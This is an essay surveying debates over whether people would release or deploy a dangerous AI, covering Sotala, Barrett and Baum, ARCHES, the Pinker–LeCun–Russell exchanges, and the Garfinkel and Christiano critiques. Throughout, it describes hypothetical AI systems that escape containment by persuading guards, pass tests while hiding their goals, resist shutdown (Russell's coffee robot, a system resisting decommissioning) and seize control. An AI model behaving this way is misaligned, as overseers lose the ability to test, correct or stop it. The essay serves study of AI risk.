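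The summary lists five motives for doing so. Four of them appear with examples in an earlier post, Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), which draws on a longer survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy's *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015).

- **Profit or competition.** A company whose rivals let AI run their business may have to do the same. Established companies have a lot to lose if the AI goes wrong, so start-ups may go first. Financial firms already trusted trading programs with enormous sums, although a software glitch cost Knight Capital $440 million in 2012.
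- **Crime or terrorism.** Sotala added this motive in 2018.
- **Ethics or philosophy.** The designers may come to see the AI as something like their child, and think it wrong to keep it locked up.
- **Confidence.** They may believe that the AI is too weak to do harm, or that it shares human values. They may even be right.
- **Desperation.** A person who is dying, or losing a war, may free a dangerous AI because it offers the only hope.

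Confidence is the motive in Bostrom's story, and the only one of the five motives that depends on a mistake about the machine. A desperate person may understand the danger perfectly. Someone who faces certain death and cares only about surviving has reason to free a machine with a 5 percent chance of saving them, even if it will otherwise kill everyone. Better tests would not change this person's mind, though they might help when the motive is confidence, and perhaps when it is profit, if they persuaded insurers or shareholders.

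Sotala also describes an AI that stays confined but ends up in control. Officially, it may only give advice, but if the advice has never been wrong, few employees will risk their jobs by rejecting it. Sotala gives the example of robots that point out hostile snipers to soldiers. Once the soldiers trust such a robot, they are in effect carrying out its orders, and giving it a gun would only remove a formality. Under the broad definition of deployment, the confined AI has been deployed even though nobody released it, and there may have been no moment when anyone could have refused to deploy it.

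Having several possible motives for release makes the danger harder to rule out. As a hypothetical example, if each of the five motives had an independent 10 percent chance of leading somebody to free a dangerous AI, the chance that at least one would do so would be 41 percent. Sotala's summary contains no such figures. Listing the motives does not show that any of them is likely, and they may not be independent, since one strict law or one frightening accident could weaken several at once. The list does show why a reliable box may not be enough. A box protects the world only if the AI's owners want to keep it inside, and the next group to build a dangerous AI may not want to.

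### A fault tree

In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) come closer to treating failed containment as a premise. They use a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to analyse nuclear power plants. It shows the accident at the top and the combinations of events that could cause it below. An AND gate means that all the events under it must happen, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough.

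Six conditions must all hold for a catastrophe in their tree. It must be possible for an AI to improve itself into a superintelligence, and people must build a "seed AI" to begin the process. Containment must fail. Human attempts to give the AI safe goals must also fail, and the AI must not make its own goals safe. Finally, nothing must deter the AI from acting on its unsafe goals. The failure of containment is the step that earlier versions of the argument had left out.

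In Barrett and Baum's account, the deployment step is only partly a human decision. They define containment to include any limit that keeps the AI from becoming superintelligent and any barrier that keeps a superintelligence from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Their text joins the failures of these two first with "or" and then with "and". Only "and" fits the definition, because success at either stage would prevent the advantage.

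Containment of a superintelligence can fail in two ways. The AI may escape, perhaps by persuading its guards or pretending to malfunction, or its developers may never build a barrier, because they can't, think it wouldn't work, or want their AI to gain the advantage. Review boards could make the second failure less likely by requiring containment, while better confinement helps only against escape. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30 percent chance that developers use no barrier, and a 50 percent chance that any barrier they do use fails. The total chance of failure is then 65 percent, and a perfect barrier would reduce it only to 30 percent.

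The tree has no obvious place for a team that contains its AI successfully and later releases it on purpose. Sotala's dying owner would have to count either as having no containment or as a guard whom the AI persuaded. The tree shows where a human decision might matter but not how much, because the paper gives no probability for any branch. It describes the uncertainties as too great to quantify without much more research.

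### Five deployment events

Critch and Krueger gave the most detailed classification of how a dangerous system might come into use. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* calls an AI system prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and if no group of people could stop or reverse the change. A prepotent system is also misaligned, in the paper's sense, if humanity could not survive the result. A deployment event occurs when somebody deploys a system that is already both prepotent and misaligned, or when a system already in use becomes both.

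The paper sorts such events by whether a single team of developers was responsible and, if so, whether that team recognized that the system was or would become prepotent, recognized that it was misaligned, and permitted its deployment. If all of these conditions hold, the deployment was voluntary.

| Event | Example | Human decision |
|---|---|---|
| Uncoordinated development | One group runs a powerful system for developing machine-learning software. Another publishes an algorithm, which the system uses to gain the one ability it lacked. | Each group decides to release its own product. Nobody decides to release the combination. |
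| Unrecognised prepotence | A team deploys a system that people could stop, then pays too little attention as it becomes unstoppable. | The team decides, but misjudges the system's power. |
| Unrecognised misalignment | A team knows that its system is prepotent, hopes to change the world for the better, and overestimates how well the system is aligned. | The team decides, but misjudges the system's safety. |
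| Involuntary deployment | Hackers steal a system that its developers were studying because they thought it dangerous, and run it. | The developers refuse. The hackers decide, perhaps without knowing the danger. |
| Voluntary deployment | People who do not care whether humanity survives deploy a system whose side effects will destroy it. | The developers decide, and know what they are doing. |

Some involuntary deployments happen without anyone deciding to deploy the system. The developers may release it by accident, which the paper compares to a meltdown at a nuclear power plant, or the system may adopt its own deployment as a goal and find a way to achieve it. In other cases, people decided to deploy the system long before, when it was reasonable to do so. A war, for example, could destroy so much of humanity's capacity to respond that people could no longer survive a system they had been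 able to control, even though the system had not changed.

Four of the five events usually involve somebody choosing to put something into use, so the classification gives human decisions a much larger role than the escape story did. Yet only the last event covers the decision that sceptics find hardest to believe, which is to deploy a system known to be both unstoppable and deadly. The paper attributes that decision to indifference, malice or confusion, which includes developers being persuaded by bad moral arguments, possibly from an AI. These motives are unusual, and the paper places ordinary companies with ordinary reasons to hurry in a second tier of "hazardous social conditions". Citing Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, it argues that an unsafe race makes all five events more likely, because hurried teams overlook dangers and neglect security, and a military group that is losing might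 deploy its system in desperation.

This separation hides an important case, Katja Grace's example of a developer who thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the system is dangerous and deploys it to save a career. The developer has neither recognised the misalignment nor quite overlooked it. If the system turns out to be deadly, the event would probably count as unrecognised misalignment under the paper's questions, along with honest mistakes. For honest mistakes, the paper proposes a rigorous science of alignment, which might raise or lower the developer's estimate but would not change how much risk the developer is willing to take. Changing that requires the paper's remedy for races, which is to reduce the incentive to take risks that society would not accept.

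### Why the main argument stayed the same

Armstrong and colleagues assume that an AI disaster is possible and ask what makes one more likely. Barrett and Baum wanted a structure that others could later put numbers into. The preface to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* states that its primary goal is not to make the case that AI is likely to threaten human existence, and addresses researchers who are already concerned. People who accept the danger want to know all the ways it could arise, so that they can block them. They have less need to know whether the case for the danger would still hold if developers were sensible.

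To answer critics, Sotala offered voluntary release as an alternative to escape. The argument that an AI will escape or somebody will release it still holds if nobody would release it, as long as one expects it to escape. Release becomes a premise only when the argument would fail without it. People who expected a single machine to leap far ahead of humanity and perform a treacherous turn did not need that premise.

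The usual statement of the argument did not include a decision to release the AI. Nicholas Agar's *Don't worry about superintelligence*, a critique of Bostrom, summarises the argument as going straight from an intelligence explosion to a superintelligence that could cause human extinction. Agar disputes the conclusion, arguing that it is rational to assume we will solve the control problem. Even a popular account of the race, the blogger Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), focuses on who finishes first. It sets a "Dr. Good", who will test his AI until he is confident it is safe, against a "Dr. Amoral". By contrast, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists the possibility that a dangerous capability is never deployed as one of the barriers to catastrophe, and treats competitive deployment as a separate pathway.

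## Public sceptics, 2018 to 2019: nobody would be foolish enough to release it

By 2018 specialists had listed many reasons why somebody might release a dangerous machine, but the best-known form of the argument still left them out. Two famous scientists who did not work on AI risk each objected that the catastrophe could happen only if brilliant engineers behaved like fools. They were Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning who was then chief AI scientist at Facebook.

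### Pinker's objection

Pinker made his case in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), a book about human progress. *We're told to fear robots*, the version of the passage published in Popular Science, addresses two fears, the first being that an intelligent machine would want to rule. Pinker replies that being smart is not the same as wanting something. Humans combine intelligence with a taste for dominating rivals because natural selection is competitive, and a designed machine need not share that taste. One can still imagine a malevolent, tamper-proof "Doomsday Computer", but his advice is "Don't build one."

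The other fear is that a machine would pursue a harmless goal too literally, for instance by flooding a town to keep the water behind a dam at the right level. Pinker thinks such stories are self-refuting, because people would have to be able to design an all-powerful AI and yet be "so moronic" as to give it control of the universe without testing it. The AI would also have to be able to work out how to rewire brains but not what its owners meant.

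Pinker's later essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), gives a historical reason for trusting the engineers. Death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, he writes, because governments and engineers studied the accidents and changed rules and designs. He finds it absurd that the same people would suddenly hand the physical world to untested machines. In *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), an email that the biologist Jerry Coyne posted on his blog, Why Evolution Is True, Pinker adds that even his food processor has a safety guard.

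Pinker does not number his steps, but his remarks amount to something like this:

1. Anyone able to build an AI that could overpower humanity would be a very competent engineer.
2. Competent engineers test a machine before they give it control of anything important, and the tests would reveal a disastrous fault.
3. Engineers who found such a fault would repair it, or would withhold the machine if they could not, because they have every reason to avoid a disaster.
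4. So nobody will give such a machine control.

One can accept every premise of Bostrom's argument, as Danaher laid it out, and still expect the machine's makers not to release it. The sceptics object to the unstated step from "could" to "will".

Some of Pinker's other points do contradict stated premises. He doubts that a brilliant machine would misread its instructions, which amounts to doubting that it would end up with goals unlike ours. He also argues that without human cooperation an AI would remain "an impotent brain in a vat", since it would need factories, power and robots that only people could give it. This matters for the deployment step because, if he is right, a machine cannot simply escape and take over, so the argument for catastrophe needs a premise about what people will choose.

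Pinker's objection has two weaknesses. In Bostrom's scenario, the researchers test their machine at length and it passes because it is waiting for its chance, so Pinker needs the second half of step 2 as well as the first. His accident figures also describe people learning from accidents. Engineers made cars safer by studying a great many crashes, which is a good reason to trust them with faults that first cause small accidents, but not with a fault whose first accident would leave nobody alive to study it.

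### The Facebook exchange

In September 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published an opinion piece in Scientific American, *Don't Fear the Terminator*. Like Pinker, they argued that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. LeCun posted the piece on Facebook, where Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook, disputed it. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) reproduces the thread.

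Russell described a toy mathematical model of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. However small the chance of being switched off, the robot's best plan includes pressing the button, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is off. This requires no hatred or survival instinct.

LeCun answered that he fully understood this but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people could design superintelligent machines and still give them idiotic objectives. One would have to be "unbelievably stupid", he wrote, to build open-ended objectives into such a machine without safeguards, and rather incompetent not to include a way of adding more safeguards later. He compared it to building a car without brakes, which would kill people but which nobody does. If the safeguards failed, he argued,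 people could attack the machine physically or build a second machine solely to neutralise it. He thought the specialised machine would win every time if it had similar computing power.

LeCun's objection resembles Pinker's but concerns design rather than release. He was denying a stated premise of the older argument, that it is hard to make a machine pursue what its makers want. Russell later blurred the difference when he retold the exchange in a debate with Pinker, the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell* (2020). In his retelling, LeCun said that it would be stupid to put a wrong objective into a powerful system "and then deploy it on a global scale", though LeCun's original sentence did not mention deployment.

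Showing that adequate safeguards are hard to write would refute LeCun but not Pinker, who can still say that engineers who lack them will leave the machine off. Another participant, the AI researcher Francesca Rossi, asked why we would build machines that are not aligned to our values, and granted in the same comment that aligning them was still a research challenge. If such machines become possible before anyone has met that challenge, developers would have to choose to wait, and she did not explain in that comment why they would.

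### Whether tests would reveal the fault

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) argues that when engineers gave a machine the wrong objective, they could switch it off, correct it and try again because the machine was weak. A much more capable machine with the wrong objective might deceive people into thinking the objective was reasonable, to gain time. This is the treacherous turn again, and it contradicts step 2.

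In the 2020 debate Russell gave a reason that does not involve deception. Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of examples and still missed a fault in its arithmetic. Testing an AI that acts in the world is harder, because its makers need to know how its actions will change the world. To be confident, they would have to simulate the whole world and every way the machine might use it.

This is the best reply to Pinker's objection as he worded it, because it explains how careful and well-meaning engineers could release a deadly machine by trusting their tests too much. It does not explain why engineers who know how limited their tests are would release one, and anyone persuaded by Russell's book would know this. The Pentium fault was also not a catastrophe, since Intel could replace the chips.

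Russell accepted much of the objection as a forecast. He told Pinker that he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy us. He thought we would probably get early warnings and, if we could not solve the problem, would probably put very strong restrictions on further development. This forecast is close to step 3, and it depends on the warnings leaving enough time to act, a question that Ben Garfinkel and other critics soon took up in more detail. Russell's book allows for a worse case. In a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Russell's Human Compatible*, he writes that if an intelligence explosion comes before we can control even slightly superhuman machines, there will be no time left.

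Russell did not accept Pinker's conclusion that warnings about AI are unnecessary. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), he writes that a culture of safety consists of people who point out how things could fail and find ways to prevent it. His book compares Pinker to someone who sees a hit-and-run accident and says that nobody should call an ambulance, because someone will. This is a fair answer to Pinker's advice, but it doesn't refute his prediction, since Pinker could reply that people like Russell will always give warnings.

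### Whether the fault would be easy to fix

Russell mostly argued a different point, that nobody knows how to write the safeguards. Any list of what people care about will leave things out. Nobody would think to include the colour of the sky, because nobody is considering changing it, yet many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. Worse, a powerful optimiser will tend to push omitted things to extremes if doing so helps even slightly with the listed ones.

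Pinker kept replying that only a fool would give a machine a single goal, and that real machines have several, as a car has brakes and a muffler as well as an engine. Russell called this a red herring, because however many goals a machine has, they add up to one ranking of possible futures, and a ranking with a thousand terms may still omit a million others. The machine may detect that people dislike what it is doing and still continue, because nothing in the usual way of designing AI makes it take account of goals that nobody gave it.

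This is a strong answer to LeCun, because carmakers know what a brake has to do, but nobody can list in advance everything a superintelligent machine should not do. LeCun had partly allowed for this from the start by calling for a way to add safeguards later. Further down the thread, he suggested both sides might agree that no one can foresee every effect of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to change a machine's objectives when bad effects emerge. His answer therefore relies on correcting a machine already in use, and it fails if the machine resists correction, as the coffee robot does. LeCun doubted that anyone would build a dangerous machine by accident.

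The same reply works much less well against Pinker. He liked to quote Russell's remark that civil engineers do not talk about "building bridges that don't fall down", because they just call it building bridges. But if nobody knew how to make a bridge stay up, we would expect people to take the ferry instead of crossing it. In its discussion of Pinker's two premises, *Human Compatible* quotes only the one about a brilliant machine making stupid mistakes and omits the one about people handing control to a machine they have not tested.

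### Whether they would go ahead anyway

Only a few remarks in the thread address what people would do if they knew a machine was unsafe. Richard Mallah, of the Future of Life Institute, replied to Rossi that there were "strong socioeconomic drives" to make money from AI before it was safe enough. His reply briefly states the deployment step, but none of the other participants discussed it directly.

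Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for work on deep learning, asked how anyone could guarantee, even if there are ways to make AI safe, that no one would act stupidly, or more likely greedily, and unleash a dangerous one. He pointed out that companies had already lied to sell cigarettes and oil. Pinker's objection is about what a competent engineer would do, but if one release is enough to cause a catastrophe, the objection has to hold for every group that can build the machine. Bengio had guessed that LeCun and Zador would be content with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the alignment problem. If each developer instead had a 99.9 percent chance of behaving responsibly, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them would do so is 99 percent with ten developers and 37 percent with a thousand.

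LeCun's second machine is meant to stop a dangerous AI that somebody has released. But it would have to be ready in time and have comparable computing power, and its makers would have to solve the alignment problem for it.

Russell offered two real cases, the first of which was Facebook itself. When LeCun mentioned that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, Russell replied that it had stopped because clicks were the wrong objective, so competent people had put a wrong objective into a system that reached billions. LeCun found this unremarkable, because the company had noticed the side effects and corrected them. Both were partly right. The case refutes the idea that only idiots release badly designed systems, but it does not show anyone releasing a system that they expected to be ruinous, and the company did have time to change course.

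The second case was fossil fuels. LeCun had claimed that existential threats to humanity have to be designed as such. Russell asked whether anyone had designed climate change, and said that oil companies had foreseen global warming five decades earlier and had campaigned successfully to keep burning carbon. When Russell repeated the comparison in 2020, Pinker offered what he called a simpler explanation: people like energy, fossil fuels are the most convenient source, and nobody has had to pay for the damage.

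Pinker meant this to counter the idea that an industry is a kind of superintelligence. But his explanation describes an externality, which doesn't require anyone to be stupid. If AI developers are in the same position, step 3 of his objection fails.

Oil executives and AI developers are only partly in the same position. An oil executive will probably die before the worst of the warming, and each barrel adds almost nothing to it, whereas a developer who released a deadly AI might be among the first to suffer. The comparison makes it plausible that people would release a system with a small or disputed chance of disaster, but gives little reason to think they would release one they were sure would kill them.

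*Human Compatible* also contains evidence of restraint. More than fifty countries prohibit inheritable changes to the human genome, and Russell judges that the ban has worked almost completely, although in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited human embryos, at least two of which had led to live births. Russell warns that general-purpose AI would be harder to police, because gene editing is easy to identify, needs special equipment and belongs to a branch of medicine that is already closely supervised. At a workshop in 2018, Russell was asked what he would do if superintelligence were certain to arrive within a decade. He said he would persuade developers to put off machines that act in the world and build ones that only answer questions. He thought they might agree, because such a machine would still be worth trillions of dollars.

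Only the reply from incentives addresses Pinker's point about what people would knowingly do. It was also the least developed reply in the 2019 thread. Mallah did not say how strong the pressure to make money was, and Bengio did not say how many people would be able to act on it.

LeCun's and Bengio's views have since diverged further. In October 2023, LeCun still called fears of extinction "preposterous", according to Business Insider's *You're wrongly conditioned by sci-fi to believe robots want to kill humans* (2023). Bengio, who in 2019 thought it reasonable to expect a solution, later chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which warns about unchecked release decisions.

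## Critics inside the field, 2018 to 2020: what is left if progress is gradual

Pinker and LeCun thought the danger was largely imaginary. Between 2018 and 2020, a few people who worked on AI risk and still thought it important also criticized the argument for it. They doubted that one system would suddenly leap ahead of all the others. If progress is gradual, people will use many weaker systems, and have a chance to see their flaws, before any system can overpower humanity. Anyone who still expects a catastrophe must then explain why people would keep deploying more powerful systems anyway.

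### Garfinkel's criticism

In 2018 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a talk called *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* at an effective altruism conference. Members of that movement try to work out how to do the most good, and some were changing careers to work on AI. Garfinkel asked whether the published arguments justified so much interest.

The case that an AI accident could ruin humanity's future rested mostly on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Yudkowsky's essays, and a handful of shorter pieces. Many AI researchers found it implausible, but hardly any had written down, point by point, where they thought it went wrong. Most of the texts also came before the rise of deep learning, the training of large neural networks on which modern AI depends.

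Garfinkel found much the same story in all of them. A single system makes a massive jump in ability, its makers give it a simple goal, and it pursues that goal in ways they never intended. In the best-known toy version, the owner of a paperclip factory finds a superintelligent machine on his doorstep, with a slot for a goal. He puts in a note that says "maximize paperclip production", and the machine takes over the world's resources to make paperclips.

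Garfinkel saw no clear reason to expect such a jump. The order of events in the story also seemed wrong to him, because the machine becomes capable before it has a goal, whereas researchers usually train a system towards a goal and its abilities grow along the way. People can't state their preferences precisely, but they can't state precisely how to recognise a face or fly a helicopter either, and machines have learned to do both.

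The point about helicopters is weaker than it looks. It shows that training can produce subtle behaviour nobody could have written down, but a machine waiting for its chance would also behave well in training. The point about the order of events matters more for the deployment step. One reader objected online that an accident could happen in either order, but granted that if the goal comes first, there is a period in which people might contain and test the machine, since it cannot yet escape or hide its intentions. The factory owner has no such period. He does decide to deploy the machine, but without a trial run, and the story gives no reason to think a real company would do the same.

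Garfinkel developed the point about gradual progress in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), a podcast interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. He described a world in which AI systems take over a few more human tasks each year. By the time one system can do everything a person can, other machines have been doing most things better than people for years. If making AI behave as intended is fundamentally difficult, people in that world will probably have noticed by then, because some fairly important system will have gone wrong without destroying anything irreplaceable.

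He thought that noticing a problem early helps but does not solve it. People have seen climate change coming for a long time and have not dealt with it adequately, but he thought they were still better off than if the climate had changed overnight.

In the interview Garfinkel also criticised the common argument that advanced machines will probably be dangerous because most possible machines would be. Nobody predicts that aeroplanes will fly with open windows, although all but one of the possible arrangements leave at least one window open. To make a prediction, one has to examine whether the process that produces the machine favours harmless designs. That process includes customers, who would reject an aeroplane with open windows. An author who infers danger from the number of dangerous designs therefore leaves out the deployment step and most of the engineering. The comparison makes the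 AI developers' task look somewhat easier than it is, since an open window is easy to see and a bad goal may not be.

Some readers thought Garfinkel had been unfair to the older texts. *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments*, a pair of recorded talks for an online reading group, objects that several of the arguments he attacked do not appear in *Superintelligence* or in Yudkowsky's published debate with the economist Robin Hanson. The speaker also complained that a podcast is a poor place for such criticism because the listener cannot tell which passage the critic has in mind. This complaint is partly fair to the interview, but less so to the analysis that one of Garfinkel's colleagues had written by then.

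### What the sudden jump supported

In *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), Tom Adamczewski, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, examined what happens to Bostrom's argument without the discontinuity, the sudden jump in a single system's capabilities. He credited Garfinkel with many of the ideas in the analysis. He found three features in *Superintelligence*: the difficulty of alignment is the source of the danger, progress is discontinuous, and an existential catastrophe is therefore likely. The discontinuity supports the conclusion in three ways.

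Gradual progress most obviously weakens the claim that one system would gain a decisive strategic advantage. To dominate the world, a system has to be far more capable than the next-best system as well as far more capable than people. If abilities rise gradually and several developers are close together, the leading system will have rivals nearly as capable as itself and cannot act unchecked.

A jump in ability also rules out trial and error. When progress is continuous, AI stays at each level of ability long enough for people to gain experience with deployed systems, see small accidents and fix their causes. Adamczewski accepted that moderately sudden progress might bring accidents that killed thousands of people, but he thought only a very strong discontinuity could produce a single moment in which AI caused an existential catastrophe.

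The treacherous turn depends on the jump too. If there are many machines of intermediate ability, some will presumably try to hide their goals or deceive people and get caught. Suppose each misaligned system has a 10 percent chance of giving itself away (an invented figure). People would probably miss the problem if there were only one such system, but with twenty, the chance that at least one gives itself away is 88 percent, if the chances are independent. Exposure helps only if people recognise what they have seen and then remove the fault, since a poor repair might teach the next system to hide better.

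Gradual progress changes the deployment step, because people would deploy AI all the time and learn what is wrong with the weaker systems largely by using them. The hard part is then to explain why people who have seen the faults in one generation of systems would release a more powerful generation with the same faults. The argument no longer needs an explanation of why a laboratory would release a single untested superintelligence.

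Adamczewski noted that some authors had already dropped the assumption of a discontinuity. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and Katja Grace argued that if misaligned AI spread throughout the economy, human values would no longer shape the future, even with gradual progress. Others worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition wearing away what people value. Adamczewski found these arguments less detailed than the older argument, and thought the dangers unrelated to alignment were rarely existential.

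One can accept all this and still worry mainly about a jump. A commenter on *A shift in arguments for AI risk* pointed out that many people persuaded by the older argument thought a jump less likely than not, but probable enough to prepare for. Suppose such a person gives a jump a 20 percent chance and thinks it would end in catastrophe half the time. That adds 10 percentage points of risk. In the other 80 percent of cases progress is gradual, and the risk depends on whether people would carry on regardless. If the chance of catastrophe in those cases is 5 percent, they add 4 points. If it is 25 percent, they add 20, and most of the risk then comes from the part of the argument that authors had developed least.

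### Why people might carry on

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote a newsletter on the field, replied to Adamczewski in a short comment that he was not satisfied with the idea that people would fix misalignment early. He argued that even if people could see the fault in an early system, it might not be easy to fix, and in the meantime the system could still be useful because it was "aligned enough" at its low level of ability.

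This answer is stronger than it may first appear, because it doesn't require anyone to be deceived or reckless. A company might use a purchasing program that sometimes misreports its results to look more successful. The owners know this, check its reports, and lose a little money, but they are right to keep the program because it saves them far more. The same tendency might be disastrous in a program that ran the whole company and understood how its owners checked. But at each step from the first program to the second, the owners can compare the new version with one they were right to keep.

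Shah's reply explains why people would deploy weak systems they know are flawed. It only partly explains why they would continue once the stakes were high, because a fault that is tolerable in a weak system may become intolerable well before it becomes irreversible. Shah did not claim otherwise. He expected humanity to handle the problem if it arose, but mostly because he had a general faith in people's ability to cope. He thought the field still lacked a concrete account of why the problem would not happen or how someone would fix it.

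Another commenter on Adamczewski's analysis, who is unnamed, described how people might keep working on AI even after it had done serious harm. In this scenario, accidents grow worse over years or decades until one is existential. Either alignment proves very hard, or safe machines prove much weaker than unsafe ones and people cannot resist tinkering with the stronger kind. Each accident sets off a bitter and politicised argument about what to do. Some countries ban the research, while others speed it up on the theory that smarter systems will help solve the problem.

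The commenter offered this as "just a thought" and left much unexplained. Accidents sometimes produce agreement, as in the history of transport safety that Pinker cited, and a disaster that killed thousands might frighten even rival governments into acting together. The two technical assumptions make the scenario plausible. If nobody knows how to make a powerful machine safe, people learn from an accident that they have a problem but not how to fix it, and the only sure remedy is to stop altogether. A government that believes it is close to a solution, or that its rivals will not stop, has a reason to keep going after each accident.

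How much people learn from accidents also depends on how quickly the systems improve. The commenter was fairly confident that a transition lasting 200 years would be slow enough, and increasingly unsure about anything faster. "Gradual" in this debate means only that no single system makes a sudden leap, so a gradual transition can still be fast. If it takes three years to understand a failure and agree on a remedy, but a much stronger generation of machines arrives every year, people will always be repairing systems three generations old.

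### Christiano's account without a jump

Christiano's short essay *What failure looks like* (2019) gives the fullest picture of a catastrophe without a sudden jump in AI capabilities. It tells two connected stories in place of the usual image of a malicious machine that takes its creators by surprise and quickly overpowers everyone else.

In the slower story, society uses AI to pursue goals that are easy to measure. It is easier to train a machine to persuade Bob to vote for Alice than to help Bob work out whether he should, because only persuasion gives a quick, countable result. Companies will use AI to increase profit, police forces to reduce reported crime, and politicians to make voters feel that someone is looking after them. At first these measures roughly track what people care about. They stop doing so when AI optimizes them hard enough, so that police AI, for example, lowers the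 number of complaints by suppressing them. People notice and correct some of this, but as the systems grow more complex they hand the corrections to AI too, and that AI also works toward measurable targets.

The other story ends more violently. Training tries out huge numbers of patterns of behaviour and keeps those that score well. A system that understands the world and wants influence will score well, because performing well is a good way to obtain influence. Such systems are useful and look harmless at first. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated corporation runs off with its money or a law-enforcement system resists being decommissioned. Eventually the world depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. Influence-seeking systems then no longer have a reason to cooperate, and a war or a serious cyberattack might set off a cascade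 of failures that ends human control.

The essay's two stories depend on people deploying AI widely and continuing to do so as the trouble mounts, though nobody in either story decides to release a machine that will destroy humanity. Christiano writes that the essay envisions "reasonably broad deployment of AI", and that such deployment becomes less likely the faster AI progresses. If progress is very fast, he expects much the same problems to occur inside a single laboratory.

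He gives several reasons why people would not stop, but he scatters them through the two stories rather than setting them out as an argument. Countries that slowed down would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. People really would be getting richer for a while, so well-informed observers could honestly disagree about whether anything was wrong. Most people might come to understand that automated systems sometimes act against their owners, but no one could say how large the overall risk was. Precautions would be expensive, and people might not take them without a clear warning.

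Christiano adds that the warning may never come, because if people deal efficiently with small failures, there may be no medium-sized ones to frighten them before the final catastrophe. This reverses the main point of Adamczewski and Garfinkel. Learning from small accidents was supposed to make gradual progress safe, but here it would remove the evidence that might have persuaded people to stop. Whether it would do so depends on what the repairs accomplish. The absence of larger accidents is good news if engineers fix the underlying fault each time. But if they only remove the systems that get caught, they are selecting for systems that don't get caught, and Christiano thinks that rewarding machines for seeming nice has this effect.

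Christiano's one sentence about countries that slow down is the closest the essay comes to defending the deployment step. The claim is plausible for a country acting alone, but Christiano does not say how far or how soon such a country would fall behind, or why countries could not agree to slow down together.

One reason for the brevity is that Christiano was describing failure, not arguing that it was likely. He explained in the comments that he was picturing "the most probable cases where people fail", not a world where no one tries to make AI safe. He expected people to solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he guessed that the failure to align AI made the future about 10 percent worse in expectation, and added that he had more or less made the number up. An author who is only describing failure can assume continued deployment,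 but readers need a reason to expect it if they want to know how worried to be.

Two other commenters questioned whether the gradual story would stay gradual. Carl Shulman, who had co-written the 2013 model of an AI race, thought the middle stage of the story was unstable. If people had fairly well aligned AI, they would use it to make better-aligned AI and to undo earlier damage, such as the manipulation that came from maximising clicks on Facebook. If they had already lost the power to undo such damage, they would go on to lose nearly everything. On this view, continued deployment is dangerous only if it continues after people can no longer reverse it, and before then it may even help.

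Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to these debates, described how a decisive strategic advantage could arise without any sudden invention. AI-run companies might gain enormously by merging, because machines can combine their goals and so avoid the quarrels that make large human organisations inefficient. Some countries would forbid such mergers for safety, while others would permit them to get ahead, until one AI ran a whole economy, outgrew the rest of the world and carried out a treacherous turn. Christiano thought this would worsen the risks he had described. The scenario also shows that the link Adamczewski drew between a sudden jump and a decisive advantage is weaker than it seemed, provided that at least one government keeps deploying AI after others have stopped.

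Christiano placed the point at which reversal becomes impossible well before any visible disaster. He told Shulman that by the time robot armies are killing people, it is long past time to act, and that the interval between losing control and an outright takeover might be about a year. Two years later, in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, he compared the advanced systems to 100 billion employees to whom people have delegated their work. Once they exist, people have no other way of getting the work done, and the employees could stop anyone who tried to go back. He said that almost everyone doing anything in the world, counting the machines, would be against going back.

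When asked about this intuition after his 2018 talk, Garfinkel agreed that people might keep handing over responsibility until they could no longer back out, but he did not expect that to happen soon unless things went quite wrong. He also doubted that anyone working today could do much to shape the handover if it took a thousand years.

### The charge of justification drift

Towards the end of that talk, Garfinkel warned his audience to watch for "justification drift". If a community's concern about AI stays constant while its reasons for the concern change, he said, people should treat this like a warning light on a car's dashboard, because they may have decided what to believe first and looked for reasons afterwards. He admitted to some drift of his own, as he had started out worried about accidents and now gave more weight to political instability. He had also met technical researchers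 who used to fear an intelligence explosion and were still worried about existential accidents, but for reasons that no longer required one massive jump.

The suspicion is reasonable. Someone might put the risk at 20 percent because they expect a sudden jump, then come to think a jump very unlikely but keep the same figure because of competition between developers. If they already knew about competition, they should have counted it before, and their earlier figure should have been higher. If they left it out because they thought it unimportant, they need to explain why they now think it matters. The figure could be right, but it would be a coincidence if it had been right both times.

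Defenders of the field denied that the reasons had changed as much as Garfinkel suggested. In the online discussion *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Wei Dai disputed that people had only recently noticed the flaws in the classic arguments. Dai had pointed out several of them years earlier, while being pessimistic about AI for other reasons. Garfinkel agreed that he had not been the first, and said Hanson and Grace had written good critiques more than a decade before. Carlsmith later made a similar defence in a footnote, where he remarked that the basic thrust had stayed constant.

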